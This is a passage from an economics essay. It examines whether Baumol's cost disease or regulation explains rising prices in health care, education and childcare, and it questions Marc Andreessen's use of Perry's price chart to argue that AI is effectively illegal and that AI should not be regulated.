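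Even if doctors' pay did soar, regulation could be the reason. Alexander points out that licensing and limited training places restrict the number of doctors. If their pay fell behind engineers' pay, medical schools would probably still fill their places, so hospitals may not need to match wages elsewhere as the theory assumes. Helland and Tabarrok see American doctors' high pay as normal, because all highly skilled workers earn more in the United States than abroad. They also note that the real incomes of vets, dentists and lawyers doubled, which suggests that much of the increase reflects a general rise in the value of skill. This doesn't explain why the incomes of doctors and nurses tripled rather than doubled.

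Hospitals and schools may also use more staff for the same job. The number of doctors and nurses per person has more than doubled since 1960, but some of them provide extra treatments, which increases spending without raising the price of each treatment. The comparison is cleaner for schools, where staff per 100 pupils rose from 10 to 12.5 between 1980 and 2007 while real spending per pupil doubled. Extra staff therefore explain about a quarter of the increase.

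Some of the extra staff do paperwork. American doctors' offices employ 2.2 administrative workers per doctor, about twice as many as in Canada. Helland and Tabarrok accept that this makes American care expensive but deny that it explains the growth in costs. If administration accounted for $100 of the $1,000 spent per person in 1950, and the cost of everything else merely doubled, administration would have to account for $8,200 of the $10,000 spent today. That calculation rules out paperwork as the main cause of a tenfold rise in spending, but paperwork could still be one cause of a 65 percent excess in hospital prices.

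For tuition, a simpler explanation is that government paid a smaller share of the cost, which is the opposite of what Perry's argument predicts. By Helland and Tabarrok's figures, students at public colleges paid about half the cost of their education in 2000 and nearly three-quarters in 2015. If costs per student had only kept pace with wages, this shift alone would have raised what students pay by almost 50 percent relative to wages, more than the 29 percent excess. The comparison isn't exact, because their figures include room and board and leave out private colleges, but the shift probably accounts for much of the excess.

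Hospital prices are harder to explain. Helland and Tabarrok dismiss growing monopoly power as a cause because growth in health spending has slowed since the 1960s, but that is spending per person rather than hospital prices, which accelerated in 2025. The four largest firms' share of national sales also can't show whether a town has only one hospital. Laws that let existing hospitals block new ones would add to such local monopolies, so market power and regulation may be the same problem here. Some of the excess growth in hospital prices may also be measurement error, since medical prices as a whole have risen more slowly than other prices since 2009 in the PCE index. Market power and policy seem the most likely causes of much of the rest, but mainly because the other candidates seem too small.

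### Does regulation cause the slow productivity growth?

The Baumol effect explains what happens to prices when productivity grows slowly, but not why it grows slowly. Helland and Tabarrok compare industries with fast and slow productivity growth to strawberries and huckleberries. The average strawberry farm produced 3,123 pounds per acre in 1950, and the most advanced farms can now produce 125,000. Huckleberries have proved hard to domesticate, and people still pick them in the wild. In their view, services are harder to improve than goods, and policy is not to blame.

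Perry's supporters could accept the arithmetic and still blame policy. A law that fixes the number of infants per childcare worker also fixes productivity, so prices will rise with wages, as Baumol predicted. Helland and Tabarrok acknowledge that regulation might slow productivity growth, but their only general test of this uses the index of federal rules, which doesn't include staffing ratios.

The answer probably differs between services. Helland and Tabarrok distinguish work in which labour is only an input from work in which the customer is buying the labour itself. Car buyers don't care how many hours of labour went into the car, but people who pay for a massage want the masseur's time. Many parents also want a childcare worker's time, and would object to one adult looking after ten babies even if the law allowed it.

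College teaching has more room for productivity growth than a string quartet does. At Virginia Tech, a public university, about 8,000 students a year took introductory maths in a former discount store full of computers. Four instructors ran seven courses with up to 2,000 students each, and pass rates rose. Rules evidently didn't prevent this, so regulation can't be the whole reason most colleges still teach in the old way. Housebuilding, however, is evidence that regulation matters, since productivity there grew quickly after the war and fell sharply as land-use rules multiplied.

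Comparisons between countries could help, because a policy unique to the United States can't explain a pattern that appears everywhere. In *What drives health care expenditure?* (2008), Hartwig studied 19 rich countries. Data on health prices are unreliable, so Hartwig used economy-wide figures to calculate how much faster wages grew than output per worker. Health employers have to match wages elsewhere but gain little in productivity, so health spending should grow faster when this gap widens, and Hartwig found that it did.

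Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024) later found a similar result with more countries. *Baumol’s Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* uses data on 23 countries from 1971 to 2019. Each extra percentage point of growth in the gap went with about 0.7 points of extra growth in health spending per person. The link was stronger for long-term care, which relies heavily on labour, than for acute care, which uses advanced machines. They don't claim that these correlations are causal.

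Other economists dispute the method. Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease. A replication study of Hartwig*, reproduced Hartwig's results but concluded that he had tested the wrong hypothesis, and that his data strongly reject the Baumol explanation when tested correctly. Hartwig published a reply and has continued to use the test. His measure is also an indirect way to detect uneven productivity growth. After adjusting for inflation, it is equivalent to growth in the share of national income that goes to wages, and that share can stay constant while productivity grows much faster in factories than in hospitals.

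If Hartwig is right, the pressure on health spending does not arise only under American policy. An earlier study that Celebi and colleagues build on found that differences between national health systems did not reliably predict how fast spending grew. But Hartwig tested spending, not prices, and governments regulate and subsidise health care in every country in the sample. These data can't show whether hospitals would have become more productive with much less government involvement, because none of the countries tried it.

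## Does the chart support the case against regulating AI?

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, treats it as settled that government keeps technology out of hospitals. Since 2017 he has argued that the sectors at the top of Perry's chart get more expensive because technology has not transformed them, but his explanation of why it hasn't has changed.

At the 2017 Code Conference, Marc Andreessen divided the economy into a fast sector, where software was pushing prices down, and a slow sector made up of eldercare, childcare, health care, education, construction and government (Mollman, 2023). He said the slow sector had almost no measured productivity growth and would eventually "eat the economy". This is close to Baumol's theory, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, made the connection itself. The notes to its podcast *From Jobs to Flying Cars* (Andreessen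 and Primack, 2017) describe the problem sectors as "afflicted by Baumol's cost disease". In a 2020 episode, a16z used Baumol's string quartet example to explain the price of health care, education and housing (a16z, 2020).

By March 2023 regulation had become the main explanation for the chart. Andreessen put the chart in a newsletter post called "Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment" and wrote that innovation in the expensive sectors was "virtually forbidden". He reposted it on X in January 2025, and the forum user PerkyCupcake copied out the full text in *Marc Andreessen*.

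### The forecast about jobs

The post's argument has five steps:

1. Governments, and the monopolies and cartels they protect, control education, health care and housing so tightly that technology can't lower prices there. The evidence for this is the chart.
2. Less regulated sectors adopt technology freely, so their prices keep falling.
3. The regulated sectors therefore grow as a share of the economy, and in the limit reach 99 percent of it.
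4. AI is a technology, so it is "already illegal" in most of the economy and will soon be illegal in nearly all of it.
5. AI therefore can't raise overall unemployment, even if it could do people's jobs.

Andreessen describes the chart as "adjusted for inflation", but Perry plots nominal prices. The mistake makes the increases look much larger than they are. Tuition has risen by 194 percent since 2000 in nominal terms, but by 55 percent relative to the CPI. Housing, which Andreessen says is "going to the moon", has risen by only 10 percent relative to the CPI.

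The post also predicts a four-year degree that costs $1 million. If a degree costs $100,000 today and tuition keeps rising at its average rate since 2000, about 4.3 percent a year, the price will reach $1 million in about 54 years. Wages growing at their own average rate would by then be nearly six times as high, so paying for the degree would take about 70 percent more hours of work than it does now.

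Correcting the mistake doesn't change the order of the lines, so it doesn't refute the first step. But the chart can't establish that step either, because uneven productivity growth would produce similar lines even without regulation.

The third step depends on how people respond to higher prices. Suppose regulated services take 40 percent of all spending, and their prices rise 3 percent a year relative to everything else. If people keep buying the same mix of things, the share passes half after 14 years and reaches 99 percent after about 170. If they cut back on regulated services as fast as the relative price rises, the share stays at 40 percent. Health care's share of the economy grew for decades, but Noah Smith's figures show that it stopped growing in 2009.

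The last step fails even if all the others hold. If AI were illegal in 60 percent of jobs and eliminated a quarter of the rest, one worker in ten would lose a job, and the licensing rules that keep AI out of medicine and teaching would also make it hard for those workers to enter these fields. To rule out higher unemployment, Andreessen would need the usual economic reasons for expecting new jobs to appear, which he says in the post are unnecessary.

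His firm has since returned to those reasons. George (2026) calls *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* a refresh of Andreessen's earlier writing, but the essay rests on the claim that human wants have no fixed limit, so there is no fixed amount of work to run out. George's example is farming, which fell from about a third of American employment to 2 percent without leaving the country permanently unemployed.

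In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, also published by the firm, Danco (2025) accepts that the chart "can mean different things to different people" and explains it mainly with the Baumol effect. Danco's example is air-conditioning repair, which gets more expensive when data centres bid up technicians' pay. In March 2026, Andreessen shared an essay that bases the jobs argument partly on the same effect.

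In these newer versions, AI is expected to spread widely and make the country richer, which creates demand for other work. That is hard to combine with the 2023 post, which predicted that the law would stop AI from spreading. In the same month as the repost, Andreessen offered another reassurance in a tweet quoted by Benzinga, saying that if AI did make wages crash, prices would "crash to near zero" as well. That could not happen in an economy that was 99 percent regulated services with rising prices.

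### Is AI illegal in most of the economy?

Health care businesses use AI slightly more than other businesses. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they have used it. In health care and social assistance, a sector that includes day care, the share that had used AI rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The figures for all businesses were 17.3 and 24.6 percent.

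Education is also among the leading sectors in AI use, along with information, professional services and finance, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the national survey. Construction lags, as Andreessen would expect. But agriculture and transport lag too, and manufacturing, which makes the televisions and toys at the bottom of Perry's chart, is in the lower half. The pattern looks more like a divide between desk work and physical work than one between heavy and light regulation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Those sectors include banks and law firms, which have many rules to follow.

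The survey has an important weakness as a test of Andreessen's claim. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A clinic that uses a chatbot to write emails now counts as much as one that uses AI to diagnose patients.

Workers' answers suggest that AI use in health care may be limited. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a Census survey of 6,277 employed adults in March 2026, in which health care workers reported less use than people in other occupations. The widest gap was in using AI to generate ideas, followed by administrative work. Licensing can't easily explain either gap, since tasks such as drafting a rota don't require a medical licence.

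So far the employment figures fit Andreessen's forecast better than his reason for it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 percent of firms surveyed between November 2025 and February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. About 18 percent of firms were using AI, so even if every firm that reported a change was a user, roughly three-quarters of users saw no change. The law had not kept AI out of those firms, though it may have limited how they used it. The survey counts firms rather than jobs, and AI has improved much since February, so the result is a poor guide to the next few years.

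Some laws do make AI illegal for a particular task. Illinois bars it from providing therapy, and *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, cites that law and a similar one in Nevada as warnings. Utah, by contrast, has allowed AI to renew prescriptions. Both decisions give Andreessen some support, Utah's because the state had to permit something that would otherwise have required a licensed professional. But Illinois would have had little reason to pass a ban if existing rules had already kept AI out of therapy.

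Andreessen has at times put the claim more cautiously. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, recorded in January 2024, he repeated that replacing workers with AI was illegal because so many jobs require licences. He then said that doctor licensing and teachers' unions "will basically outlaw" AI in health care and education, and called this "the risk". The claim that AI might be outlawed is much easier to defend than the claim that it already is. He had also told Recode that his firm was investing in technology for health care, education and construction, which it would have had little reason to do if the law had closed those sectors to technology.

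Danco expects governments to let AI do most of a job but require a human to perform or approve the last part. The people qualified to do that part could then charge a great deal, because the job couldn't be completed without them. This is a more plausible way for regulation to keep prices high than a ban, but the requirement alone isn't enough. A doctor who takes one minute to approve work that used to take ten can serve ten times as many patients, so prices should fall unless demand grows just as much or the supply of doctors shrinks.

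### Rules for doctors and rules for developers

The chart also appears in the argument that new rules on AI would do to software what older rules did to medicine. This policy argument is separate from the forecast about jobs, which is that old rules will keep AI out of most workplaces.

Stephen McBride, an analyst at the investment research firm RiskHedge, makes this argument most clearly in Mauldin Economics' *Where will AI fall on the "chart of the century"*. He was responding to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He reproduces Perry's chart, divides it into "regulated" and "innovated" industries, and warns that a pause would bring in politicians who would never leave. After that, he writes, "Innovation would be illegal, just like it is in healthcare and education."

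Few people in AI policy seem to use the chart to argue against regulation. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), so the main American dispute is over whether Washington should stop the states from regulating AI. Two arguments for stopping them do not depend on the chart. The usual one, as an opponent summarises it in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), is that companies would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules. The other, from the International Center for Law & Economics, is that existing laws already cover most of the harms AI might cause.

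Andreessen still blames regulation for much of what holds technology back. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he now sits on a council that advises the president on science and technology. His views may therefore matter more than they did in 2023.

McBride's main example shows the flaw in the inference from medicine to AI. He quotes the investor Joe Lonsdale about a friend, an allergist in the San Francisco Bay Area, who could supposedly see 20 times as many patients with some basic technology but is "not allowed to do that". McBride doesn't say which law forbids it. If the story is accurate, the obstacle is a rule about practising medicine, and scrapping every proposed rule for AI developers would not remove it.

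Andreessen's own policy advice has the same difficulty. In the 2024 interview he said that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. The uses "are generally regulated anyway", he said, and a drug designed by AI needs Food and Drug Administration approval like any other. Sinofsky (2023) likewise objects in *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* that people calling for special AI rules overlook how much regulation software already faces. This position is reasonable, but Perry's chart is a strange argument for it, because on Andreessen's reading the chart is evidence against the rules he wants to rely on, those on how people may use technology in hospitals and schools.

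Rules for AI developers would also affect costs differently from childcare staffing limits, which add to the cost of every place, every year. A developer pays for a safety test once per model. If the test costs $20 million and 100 million people use the model, it adds 20 cents per user. Cars have had to meet safety standards for decades while getting cheaper relative to other goods. Jones (2024) makes a similar comparison with electricity and aviation, which are heavily regulated and have kept growing.

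Some rules for developers would cost more. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that companies should have to prove AI models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon backed away from the idea, according to Mehlman's *Six-Chart Sunday*. A regulator with that power could delay a model for years or keep it off the market. That would restrict supply, as medical licensing and hospital permits do, so the comparison with medicine would be fair.

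It is also fair for some state laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the bills modelled on it cover AI that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision", such as one about insurance, education or a job. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* explains that a business using AI this way must write a risk management plan, plus an impact assessment for each use. If an assessment costs $50,000, a college with 500 teachers pays $100 per teacher and a school with five pays $10,000. Although these rules are about AI, much of their cost would fall on the organisations that use it, including some in sectors where prices are already rising fastest.

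### Harms that prices leave out

A price index does not measure effects on people other than the buyer, or the value of preventing an accident. This omission matters more for AI than for most products on Perry's chart, because the main argument for rules on AI developers is about rare and very large harms to people who may never have used the product.

Suppose buyers spend $10 billion a year on an AI service, and a safety rule raises the price by 5 percent, which costs them $500 million a year. Without the rule, there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost $200 billion. The rule halves that chance, which saves $1 billion a year on average, more than the rule costs. If the accident would cost only $50 billion, the average saving is $250 million and the rule costs more than it saves, but the price line on the chart would look the same as in the first case.

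This does not show that any particular AI rule is a good idea. The chance of a catastrophe is very uncertain, and someone who thinks it is close to zero should reject expensive precautions. But the case for a rule depends on how dangerous AI is and whether the rule would help, and consumer prices since 2000 are not evidence on either question.

### Do small rules grow into large ones?

McBride's fear that politicians would never leave can be made into a better argument than the chart provides. *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen*, a post on the blog Wood From Eden, describes how it could happen. A problem becomes fashionable, and the government passes laws and hires people to enforce them. Public attention moves on, but the staff stay and write more careful rules, and nobody cares enough to abolish them. The post's example comes from a house its author is building in Sweden, where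 a 2009 law requiring safety glass in large windows roughly doubled their price.

Rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that large technology firms are well placed to shape the rules and can afford to comply with them. He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages. Bluesky and Mastodon are small competitors to the major platforms. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

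The Mississippi case is good evidence that even a simple requirement can drive out small firms, and a legislature writing AI rules should take it seriously. The evidence that accumulating rules raise prices is weaker, since Helland and Tabarrok found no noticeable link between federal regulation and rising prices. Legislatures can also remove rules, as Congress did when it deregulated U.S. airline fares and routes in 1978. Wood From Eden concedes that some rules are necessary and that nobody knows which ones.

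Dickinson would rather rely mostly on general law, which lets people who suffer harm sue. This works well for ordinary harms, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but badly for catastrophes. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, even if an accident causes $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent such an accident. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of rules accumulating in other ways, by exempting small developers or giving each rule an expiry date.

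Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than anything on Perry's chart, because its regulator supervises the producers and exists largely to prevent rare disasters. In the 2024 interview, Andreessen recalled Richard Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear plants and blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the failure to build them. He didn't estimate how much of the failure was due to the commission and how much to high construction costs or weak demand for electricity. But if he is even partly right, safety rules for producers can hold back an industry for decades, and a critic of AI regulation would do better to study nuclear power than the price of college.
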